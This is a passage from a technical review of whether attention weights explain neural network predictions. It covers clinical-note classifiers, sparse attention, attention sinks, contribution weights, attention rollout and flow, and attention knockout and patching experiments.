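They first trained a logistic regression, a linear model that gives each word $w$ one score $\beta_w$ wherever it occurs. A large positive or negative score means that the word is strong evidence for or against the outcome. They then computed the attention weight for position $t$ as

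$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(|\beta_{w_t}|)}{\sum_k \exp(|\beta_{w_k}|)}$$

In one version, they trained the BiLSTM with ordinary attention and substituted these weights only at test time. In the other, they used the linear model's weights throughout training. The tasks were to predict readmission to hospital, death within a year, complications after knee or hip surgery, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk:

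| Task | Linear model alone | BiLSTM without attention | Learned attention | Linear weights at test time | Linear weights throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

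The BiLSTM performed worse without attention, but it did about as well when trained with the linear model's weights as with its own learned weights, even though the two sets often differed considerably. Small differences on the surgery tasks mean little, because the test sets contained only 48 patients with knee complications and 75 with hip complications.

The version that substitutes weights at test time partly answers the complaint that Jain and Wallace fitted their alternatives to each example, because one simple rule set the weights for every patient and the rest of the model stayed the same. But the substitution lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the positive cases, from 0.47 to 0.41 for death within a year and from 0.58 to 0.48 for the 25 conditions. An average score can also hide changes in individual predictions that cancel out.

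Jain and colleagues conclude that attention weights do not meaningfully explain predictions from clinical notes. Their results also show that a method can identify words useful to a model without reflecting how the model makes its predictions, since a linear model with no connection to the BiLSTM could do this. The linear model alone predicted about as well as the BiLSTM with attention, so these tasks may require little more than finding the right words.

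### What each side could claim

Jain and Wallace could point out that Wiegreffe and Pinter had themselves trained models with very different attention and equally good predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that such alternatives exist for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone who expects attention to be the only faithful explanation of a prediction. But they argue that this does not make trained attention meaningless, because most of the adversarial weights failed as guides.

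In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) add that alternatives are not necessarily as common as others had claimed. They advise researchers to test attention on their own task instead of looking for a general answer.

Both sides' claims can be true, because attention can mark informative words, as the guide test indicates, without showing how the model arrived at its prediction. Bastings and Filippova note in their summary of the debate that researchers have also trained models to give low attention to words the models still rely on.

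### Training attention to be sparse

If ordinary training doesn't produce reliable attention weights, a different kind of training might. One idea is to make most of the weights exactly zero, which Baan and colleagues tried in a summariser. *The Explanation Game* (2020) proposes classifiers with sparse attention, in which the words with non-zero weights serve as the explanation.

Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse attention makes text classifiers easier to interpret. They trained BiLSTMs and transformers on IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups, with ordinary or sparse attention, and used gradients to measure how widely each hidden state's dependence was spread across the input words. On a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence), the BiLSTM's average on IMDb was 0.71 with ordinary attention and 0.72 with sparse attention. Sparse attention gave non-zero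 weight to only a few hidden states, but each of those still depended on many words. On IMDb, the correlation between attention and importance measures fell as attention became sparser.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse in every layer of a trained language model, which limits the mixing itself. They added a gate $A_{ij}$ to each connection from position $j$ to position $i$. The gate is either 0 or 1, and the model learns the probability that it is open:

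$$P(A_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i^\top k_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

A closed gate passes on nothing, whereas a small softmax weight still passes on a little. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's average next-token loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is within the limit and eases when the loss gets too high.

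GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. Each head kept far fewer than one connection per token, so a given head contributed nothing for most tokens. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

The sparse models were much easier to analyse. In one task, GPT-2 had to continue a repeated sequence of letters. Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by their individual effects and looked for the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. They needed 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across all their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

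This is the most promising of the training methods, because a missing connection rules out a direct path for information. But a sparse heatmap explains only the sparse model. Draye and colleagues also trained the sparse model to imitate the original's output probabilities, but it may have learned a simpler way to produce them. They advise against treating the open connections as a complete explanation. Someone who has to explain a model already in use would need to replace that model with the sparse version for the heatmap to apply.

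### Training attention to match importance

Another approach rewards attention for agreeing with the effects of changing the input. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, trained transformers to produce an attention-based score for each token and used two deletion tests as training objectives. With $p(x)$ as the probability of the model's prediction and $t$ as the highest-scoring tokens, the tests are

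$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus t), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(t)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction suffers when the important tokens are removed, so it should be high. Sufficiency measures how much it suffers when only those tokens are kept, so it should be low. For ELECTRA, a small transformer, on IMDb, comprehensiveness was 0.115 with attention averaged over all layers, 0.148 with integrated gradients and 0.323 with the trained scores. Sufficiency was 0.157 with averaged attention and 0.040 with a sparse version of the trained scores.

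The comparison favours the trained scores because only they were optimised for these tests. Comprehensiveness also improves if the model learns to react more strongly when tokens are removed. A test not used in training, such as replacing words with natural alternatives, would be fairer.

*Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (Liu, 2025) uses each token's attention weight as the probability of deleting it. If deleting tokens greatly changes the model's representation of the text, training raises their attention weights. A penalty discourages deletions that damage the classification too much. On SST-2, this method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 75.2% to 84.0%.

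Liu evaluated the resulting explanations on 100 sentences in which three people had marked the most important words. The explanations agreed well with these marks, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but such agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Other researchers directly train a model's attention to focus on words that people have marked, as Yin and colleagues did for pronouns. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tried this with four transformers on six datasets in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025). It helped BERT recognise arguments about unfamiliar topics, but the results were inconsistent across tasks and models.

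*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added a control that earlier studies lacked. The researchers trained some models to attend to randomly chosen words, avoiding the marked ones where possible. These models often improved as much as those trained on the marked words. The researchers suspect that the extra objective adds noise, which keeps a model from memorising a small training set.

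They also applied SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. The training had changed the models' attention but not their SHAP scores. SHAP, like gradients, is not a ground truth, but the result suggests that a model can learn to produce the requested heatmap while relying on much the same words as before.

Training models to attend to the marked words did help when the training data contained a strong false clue. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in up to three quarters of a set of film reviews, so that positive ones had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. Models trained to attend to the marked words were less sensitive to this clue than models trained to attend to random words. The researchers measured this by swapping the punctuation in test reviews and checking the predictions, so this evidence doesn't depend on the models'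 attention weights.

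## Why weight and influence differ in transformers

Most of the classifiers in the 2019 debate had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. Transformers add further reasons why a word's attention weight can differ from its influence. The weight doesn't reflect the size or direction of the value vector it multiplies. Softmax makes a head put weight somewhere even when no position is relevant. From the second layer on, each position holds information from many words. Researchers have proposed corrections for all of these problems, but each covers only part of the computation.

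### The size of the value vector

An attention head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so a short vector adds little even with a large weight. If a head puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on vectors of length 0.1 and 2, the contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.40. The second position contributes five times as much as the first, even though a heatmap of the weights makes the first look four times as important.

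Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this length instead of the weight. A head multiplies each incoming vector $x_j$ by a value matrix $W^V$, averages the results, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W^O$. Because these steps are linear, the order doesn't matter, and the output is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

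The norm-based measure of position $j$ is the length $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$. It would be proportional to the attention weight if all the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ had the same length, but in BERT their lengths differ. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

Earlier studies found that BERT puts large weights on punctuation and on the special token that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contribute little because their transformed vectors are short. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. This agrees with the results for effective attention, which had no peak at the separator.

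BERT also gives common words less influence in a way that attention heatmaps don't show. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but a word's attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

The correction helped in translation too. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-English transformer five times and compared its cross-attention with word alignments made by hand. These are the average alignment error rates for the best layer:

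| Measure | Rows labelled with the predicted token | Rows labelled with the input token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 47.7% | 29.8% |
| Length of the contribution | 41.4% | 25.0% |

Fast-align, a separate alignment program, had an error rate of 28.4%. Part of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence token, which often had a large weight and a short vector.

A good word alignment doesn't prove that the model relied on the aligned words. Maiorca and colleagues provide more direct evidence for correcting attention totals for the size of the value vectors. With that correction, their totals matched gradient-based influence better.

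### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an example of an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but passes on little information. In decoder-only models, the sink is usually the first token. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a model that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports sinks in image and multimodal models as well.

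The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, even when no position has anything useful. Equal weights would then add the average of all the value vectors to the model's computation. The head can avoid this by putting nearly all its weight on a token with a very short value vector. For example, if it puts 0.95 of its weight on a vector of length 0.05 and spreads the other 0.05 over vectors of length 2, its output has a length of at most about 0.15.

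Some heads put their weight on the first token only part of the time. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two cases from earlier work. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise puts its weight on the first token. A head in Llama 2 7B has varied attention patterns on computer code but puts its weight on the first token on Wikipedia text.

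Ran-Milo proved that some tasks force a softmax model to form a sink. In his task, the model has to output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. A head that leaves some weight on ordinary tokens when there is no trigger can output zero only if the value vectors of those tokens are close to zero, but then it can't output their average when the trigger comes. A one-layer model that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position.

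For a model with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also constructed a solution with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1. This solution puts no weight on the first token at positions without a trigger. The sum-to-one rule is therefore enough to cause sinks in this task, though real models may have them for other reasons.

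### How a sink distorts a heatmap

A sink appears as a dark vertical stripe in the attention map, and on a linear colour scale it leaves the rest of the map nearly blank. It also affects summary statistics. Cunningham and Cirone measured the entropy of the attention weights in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where lower entropy means more concentrated weights. The average was 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it. A search for heads with concentrated attention could therefore turn up many heads that do very little.

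Leaving out the first column and rescaling the rest can make small weights look large. If a head has weights of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, with the sink first, the last two become 0.75 and 0.25. The head then looks strongly focused on one word, although it probably passes on very little from either. Voita and colleagues excluded the start and end markers in a similar way when they compared attention with the nouns that pronouns refer to.

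A model may also have more than one sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes other tokens that become sinks in the middle layers, where the first token's share of attention is lowest. Some last 2 layers and others as many as 22, so removing the first column of an attention map doesn't remove every sink.

Some stripes in an attention heatmap can carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in image transformers. One kind has a very short value vector and lets the head do nothing. The other has a value vector of ordinary length and sends the same information to many positions. The two look alike in a heatmap, but replacing the value vector with zeros made little difference for the first kind and a clear difference for the second.

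Removing the attention to a do-nothing sink also disrupted the model, even though the sink passed on almost nothing. This is probably because softmax then gives the sink's weight to other tokens, whose vectors are not close to zero.

### Why the first token?

Every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state never depends on the rest of the text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes it a natural anchor.

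Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this works in Llama and Qwen models:

1. One or two early feed-forward layers add extreme values to a few entries of the first token's vector. This happened with more than 98% of the vocabulary in first position, so it has little to do with what the token means.
2. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. The extreme entries now dominate, and the vector looks nearly the same in every prompt.
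3. The first token's key is therefore almost constant. Some heads have queries that match this key better than the keys of other tokens, and these heads form a sink.

Sun and colleagues then trained models with 7 billion parameters to see which steps were necessary. Changing how the model rescales its vectors reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 92, but their measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46.0% to 42.0%. The extreme values evidently help form sinks but aren't essential. Head size mattered much more. The measure rose steadily from 4.1% with 8 entries per key to 46.0% with 128. They think larger keys leave more room to separate the sink from other tokens.

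Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the process one step further back. Attention averages value vectors, and the first token has nothing earlier to average, so its output has a different variance from the others. By changing the attention mask to reproduce this difference at other positions, they could create sinks where they chose. This fits well with the account of Sun and colleagues, in which the feed-forward layers amplify an existing difference between the first token and the rest.

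### Models without sinks

If sinks exist because heads can't output nothing, a model that gives them another way to do so shouldn't need sinks. Qiu and colleagues tested this with a gate on each head's output $y_i$, computed from the current hidden state $x_i$:

$$\tilde y_i = y_i \odot \sigma(x_i W)$$

When the entries of $\sigma(x_i W)$ are close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. In the gated models, the first token's share of attention dropped from 46.7% to 4.8%, and from 83% to 4% in the layer with the strong sink. These models also performed slightly better. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) report in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that Qwen3-Next uses this kind of gate.

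Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, did not reproduce the effect in models with about one million parameters. Sun and colleagues did find it at 7 billion parameters, but only when the gate depended on the current hidden state. A gate based only on a token's position or identity left the sinks in place. The failure in the tiny models is therefore weak evidence against gating in general.

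OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a different solution, which adds one learned number $b$ per head to the softmax:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\exp(b) + \sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

This works like an extra position with a value vector of zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With $b = 3$, they become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the remaining 0.64 goes to the extra position.

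Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, found that gpt-oss-20b puts 34 to 48% of its attention there. Wang also trained 350-million-parameter models with and without the extra number. Without it, the first token received 11% of the attention, and its value vector was only 0.36 times as long as those of later tokens. With it, the first token received 0.7%, and its value vector had a normal length. This is good evidence that the shorter vector served to reduce the model's output.

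These designs change how to read a heatmap. In gpt-oss, the visible weights in a row sum to less than 1, and the shortfall shows how much the head's output is scaled down. In a gated model, each row still sums to 1, but the weights don't include the gate's effect, as in Voita and colleagues' English-Russian translator.

Gating may not remove every kind of sink. In the image models that Fesser and colleagues trained, it eliminated the sinks that do nothing, but it increased the number of sinks that send out shared information.

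### Direction and contribution weights

The length of a contribution can still be misleading, because vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how much each position adds in the direction of the output. With $\tilde v_j$ as the value vector after the output matrix and $o_i$ as the attention output, the contribution weight is

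$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

A position's contribution weight is the product of three factors, which are its attention weight, the relative length of its vector and the vector's alignment with the output. A negative contribution weight means that the vector points away from the output. The contribution weights sum to 1.

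Suppose three positions contribute (0.5, 0), (−0.2, 0) and (0, 0.4), with the attention weights already applied. The output is (0.3, 0.4), and the contribution weights are 0.60, −0.24 and 0.64. The first contribution is the longest, but the third has the largest contribution weight because the second cancels part of the first.

In a layer with several heads, Cunningham and Cirone take $o_i$ to be the combined output of all the heads, so a head that adds little to the layer gets small contribution weights everywhere. Attention weights don't reflect this, since each head's weights sum to 1 however little the head contributes.

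They tested the measure by removing tokens from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The procedure was:

1. In each head, give every token a score, which is its average contribution weight at all later positions.
2. To test comprehensiveness, set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measure the rise in perplexity, which should be large.
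3. To test sufficiency, do the same with the lowest-scoring tokens in a separate run. This time the rise should be small.
4. Repeat with scores based on raw attention, on attention times vector length, and on that product divided by the length of the layer's output.

In the main test, on school mathematics problems, contribution weights did better than all three alternatives for every model and removal rate, and raw attention did worst. Results on web text were similar. Cunningham and Cirone show the margin over raw attention as curves, not as a single number, but report that adding alignment produced the largest gain. In tests of knowledge and reading comprehension, Llama 3.1 also kept its original accuracy with more tokens removed when contribution weights determined which ones.

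In Llama 3.1, attention weights alone explain 45% of the variation in contribution weights for tokens after the first. Attention and length together explain 58%, and attention and alignment together explain 83%. These percentages indicate how far an attention heatmap is from the contribution weights. They can't show that contribution weights correctly measure influence, because contribution weights are defined using attention, length and alignment.

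The gap between attention and contribution is largest for the first token. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the first token received 63% of the attention but made 24% of the total contribution. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 71% and 14%. The paper lists the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion-parameter one, so one of those two rows may be a copying error.

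The main removal test did not remove sinks. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They count this against raw attention because it ranks tokens without meaning as the most important. But by the test's own standard, the collapse shows that those tokens were important to the model. The result therefore supports contribution weights only if the goal is to find the words whose content matters.

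They also argue that the sink offsets the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant tokens. In Llama 3.1, the value vectors of tokens other than the first point slightly towards each other, so their small contributions can add up. The first token's value vector points slightly away from them, with an average cosine of about −0.2, so the sink subtracts from the total. Shrinking the sink's value vector towards zero steadily raised perplexity, which would be surprising if the sink only held unused weight.

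### Mixing across layers

All these corrections describe what one attention layer takes from the vectors it receives. They don't show which words those vectors came from.

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*. They asked the model to continue lists in which no number repeats but the differences between consecutive numbers do. One list contains 411, 417, 409 and, much later, ends in 444, 450. The differences between the first three of these numbers are +6 and −8, so the number after 450 should be 442.

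From about the eighth layer on, they could read the −8 from the hidden state of 409 with a simple linear formula. Copying that hidden state into a run on a list of identical numbers made the model more likely to add the −8 there. They also copied the last token's query so that the model would attend to the right place. A heatmap would show the weight on 409, but the model retrieves the difference between 409 and 417, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that 417 was involved.

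Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Both start by allowing for the residual connections, which carry each position's own vector upward. They average the heads of a layer into one matrix $W$ and then average that with the identity matrix $I$:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

The first method, attention rollout, treats the entries of $A$ as shares of information and multiplies the matrices of all the layers:

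$$R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Take two tokens in a decoder with two layers. The first token can attend only to itself. The second puts 0.6 of its attention on the first token in layer one and 0.1 in layer two. After averaging with the identity, these weights become 0.3 and 0.05, and rollout gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.335&0.665\end{pmatrix}$$

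The second token's final vector gets 0.335 of its content from the first token. Layer two adds 0.05 directly, and the other 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 comes through the second token's own vector, which already held 0.3 after layer one. A heatmap of layer two would show only an attention weight of 0.1.

The second method, attention flow, treats the same entries as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow from an input token to the final vector. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the direct path carries 0.05 and the other carries 0.3, for a total of 0.35. The second token's flow to itself is 0.70. The two flows add up to more than 1 because the method computes the maximum for each token separately.

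Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, measured the change in the prediction, and compared these effects with the attention of the token that the classifier uses. These are average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences:

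| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the higher layers, rollout and flow were far better than raw attention. But on this task, raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing, did about as well as either method after all six layers. The gain over raw attention was also much smaller in a pre-trained model. For DistilBERT on film reviews, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

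*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises this evaluation for not using benchmarks that define relevance independently of the model. For judging faithfulness, though, effects measured on the model itself are the better standard. The paper's stronger criticism is that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, not with other ways of assigning relevance. Its own method combines attention with gradients, so the resulting map depends on the class being explained.

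Flow is also slow, because the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length. A text twice as long takes about 16 times as much work. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) used flow to trace attention from the decoder back to the source words, but whole documents would take much more computation.

Rollout ignores a good deal:

- It leaves out the value vectors, so a sink with a large weight counts as a large source of information.
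- It gives the residual connection exactly half the weight in every layer, although the real proportion varies.
- It averages the heads, which may do very different things.
- It has no negative shares, so one word can never cancel another.
- It leaves out the feed-forward layers.

In decoder-only models, masking also biases rollout toward the first token, which never receives anything from the others, so its share can only grow. If the second token divides its attention equally between the two in each of 12 layers, rollout assigns $1 - 0.75^{12}$, or about 97%, of its final vector to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema point out this bias and recommend adjusting for the number of positions each token can attend to. They ran all their tests on models without masking.

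### Better estimates, but still estimates

Together, the corrections make attention a better estimate of influence, but not a faithful explanation of the output, because the attention layers are only part of the model.

A feed-forward layer can make the effect of one contribution depend on another. Suppose one of its units outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 0.5, or zero if it doesn't, and attention supplies 0.4 from one word and 0.3 from another. The unit outputs 0.2. The words' contribution weights would be 57% and 43%, but removing either word would reduce the output to zero. Later layers may also amplify a contribution, cancel it or never use it. Contribution weights can't show which of these happens, because they compare each vector only with the output of its own attention layer.

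A word can also affect the output by changing where attention goes. In "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", suppose that "tired" acts only by changing the query at "it", so that a head's attention shifts from "street" to "animal". The value vector that reaches "it" then comes from "animal". A norm or contribution weight for that head assigns no contribution to "tired", even though replacing "tired" with "wide" would change the pronoun in the French translation. These measures treat the attention weights as fixed, as Jain and Wallace did when they computed gradients.

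The corrections still help researchers choose what to test, because they can rule out many sinks and pick out positions that would not stand out in a heatmap, with little extra computation. To find out whether the prediction needed the information from one of those positions, a researcher has to block that information at the position and let the rest of the model run.

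## Cutting and patching attention in language models

An attention cut blocks information from passing directly between two positions while the input stays the same. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how language models retrieve facts, and called it attention knockout. Activation patching is used to find where inside the model the effect of a substitution in the input is carried.

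### How an attention cut works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the last position of a prompt needs information from an earlier one.

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of the next token.
2. Run it again. In every head of the chosen layers, set the attention score from the last position to the earlier one to minus infinity, as masking already does for future tokens.
3. The softmax now gives the earlier position a weight of exactly zero and rescales the other weights so that they sum to 1.
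4. Let the rest of the model run as usual and compare the two probabilities.

*WISH* (2026) derives the rescaling. If $R$ is the set of blocked positions, each remaining weight becomes

$$\alpha'_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{1-\sum_{j\in R}\alpha_j}$$

If a head's weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, blocking the second position raises the other two to about 0.88 and 0.12. Blocking a position therefore also increases the head's weight on every other position. The increase is slight when the blocked weight was small, but blocking a sink with a weight of 0.95 makes the remaining weights 20 times as large.

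Cutting attention to a token leaves the token in the input, so other positions can still attend to it and pass its information on. A cut therefore tests one route through the model rather than the overall effect of the word, which a substitution tests.

Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a window of nine or five consecutive layers, because information blocked in only one layer can easily get through in the next. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the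 relation ("is owned by") apparently reaches the last position before information about the subject.

The vector at the subject's last token contains much more than the subject's name. When Geva and colleagues translated this vector into vocabulary tokens, nearly half of the top 50 tokens in the upper layers were related to the subject. Early feed-forward layers had added most of this information from what the model learned in training. The cut shows that the answer depended on the vector, but it doesn't show which part of the vector's contents mattered.

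The choice of layers can reverse a result. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports a model in which blocking attention to the worked examples in the prompt made the right answer less probable in some layers and more probable in others. Any cut may also impair the model generally, so researchers need a control. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) cuts other kinds of links in the same layers as a control, similar to the swap from "tired" to "exhausted" in the substitution test.

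### Patching between two prompts

For the sentences about the tired animal and the wide street, activation patching works like this:

1. Run the model on the sentence ending in "tired" and store its internal vectors.
2. Run it on the sentence ending in "wide".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one vector with its stored counterpart, for example the output of one head at "it".
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the result for "tired".

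If $m$ is the log-odds for the French pronoun "il", the share of the difference that the patch recovers is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{wide}}}{m_{\text{tired}} - m_{\text{wide}}}$$

In the earlier invented example, the log-odds were 2.20 with "tired" and −1.39 with "wide". If the patched model gives "il" and "elle" equal probability, its log-odds are 0, and the patch has recovered 39% of the difference.

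The substitution shows that the model relied on the last word. The patch links part of that effect to one head, because everything else in the run still comes from the sentence with "wide". Patching also works when "tired" matters only by moving the head's attention from "street" to "animal", which contribution weights miss, because the head's output still differs between the two sentences and the patch carries over that difference. A researcher can copy just the attention weights to test whether they alone account for it.

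High recovery means that the copied vector is enough to bring back the original answer, but the original run may not have needed it. Copying in the other direction, from the "wide" run into the "tired" run, tests whether it did. Neither patch shows where the head got its information, since lower layers may have done most of the computation.

### A study with brackets

In the string ([{}]), each closing bracket has to match the latest opening bracket still open. A model that predicts closing brackets therefore has to find one particular earlier token, and researchers know which one. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, with two layers of one head each, on such strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket. The models nearly always predicted the closing bracket correctly, even when it was at least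 ten positions from its opening bracket.

Sharma and colleagues used a linear formula to estimate from the hidden states how deeply nested a position was (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth) and, less accurately, how far apart two tokens were in the nested structure (0.35). Removing the directions in the hidden states that encoded depth had almost no effect on accuracy, and neither did removing the two main directions for distance. Removing two random directions instead lowered accuracy by 0.197 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

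In the second layer, at least 98% of the attention from a closing bracket went to the matching opening bracket. Cutting that link lowered accuracy by 0.967, while cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014.

The random cut is a weak control because a random link usually has almost no weight. Cutting a link with a weight of 0.98 makes the other weights 50 times as large, so the model receives a mixture of vectors that normally contribute very little. Some of the loss could come from this mixture.

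Patching also supports the result, and it doesn't depend on the rescaling. Sharma and colleagues replaced one opening bracket with another type and kept the cases in which this made the model's prediction wrong. They then copied vectors from the original run into the altered run at the position of the closing bracket. Copying before the second attention layer recovered none of the right answers, so the information about the bracket type had not yet reached that position. Copying after that layer recovered all of them. The full recovery is expected, because no information passes between positions after the last attention layer and the copied vector alone determines the output. Sharma and colleagues call this an "architectural identity".

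Their claim that the model doesn't use the information about depth and distance is too broad. When they removed directions encoding such information from the queries and keys, rather than from the hidden states they first tested, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The model may therefore use some of this information to direct its attention, even though it can do without it in those hidden states.

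Sharma and colleagues repeated the tests with English sentences built from a template, in which a verb had to agree with its subject with up to three distracting nouns between them. Four models, trained from different random seeds, were right more than 99% of the time. In three of them, cutting the link from the subject to the verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also moved some of the information in the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they cut the link in both layers. One of the bracket models had also learned to find the matching bracket in its first layer.

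An attention heatmap of the right layer would have been a good guide to what these models' predictions depended on. But the models had only one head per layer, and a single earlier token determined each answer. The template also removed the extra clues to grammatical number that ordinary English often contains. A large language model has many more ways to get the same information.

### Adding attention instead of removing it

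Instead of cutting attention, Dangal and Shakya gave function words 16 to 24% more of it and found no overall benefit in any of their four language models. One model appeared to do worse, but the evidence for this comes from only two random seeds.

The percentages are relative. In OPT-1.3B, the average weight on such a token five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and in the smallest LLaMA model from 0.0112 to 0.0139. The lack of an effect is hard to interpret because these changes are small and were confirmed only at that distance. In OPT-1.3B, the results improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and worsened by 0.3 points at 40 to 90.

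Dangal and Shakya also tested whether the rate at which average attention falls with distance predicts how well a model retrieves facts. Each prompt contained four facts about invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smallest LLaMA in 58.5%. Between 5 and 80 tokens, average attention fell by 81.7% in OPT and by 89.7% in LLaMA, so the model that kept more of its attention also retrieved better. This contradicts Dangal and Shakya's claim that the retrieval results are the opposite of what attention would predict, but two models are too few to establish a general link in either direction.

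Both models retrieved facts more successfully at longer distances, where their attention was weaker. This is a better argument against using average attention as evidence of context use, but still an uncertain one, because the spacing between the facts also changed with distance.

### Influence through text already written

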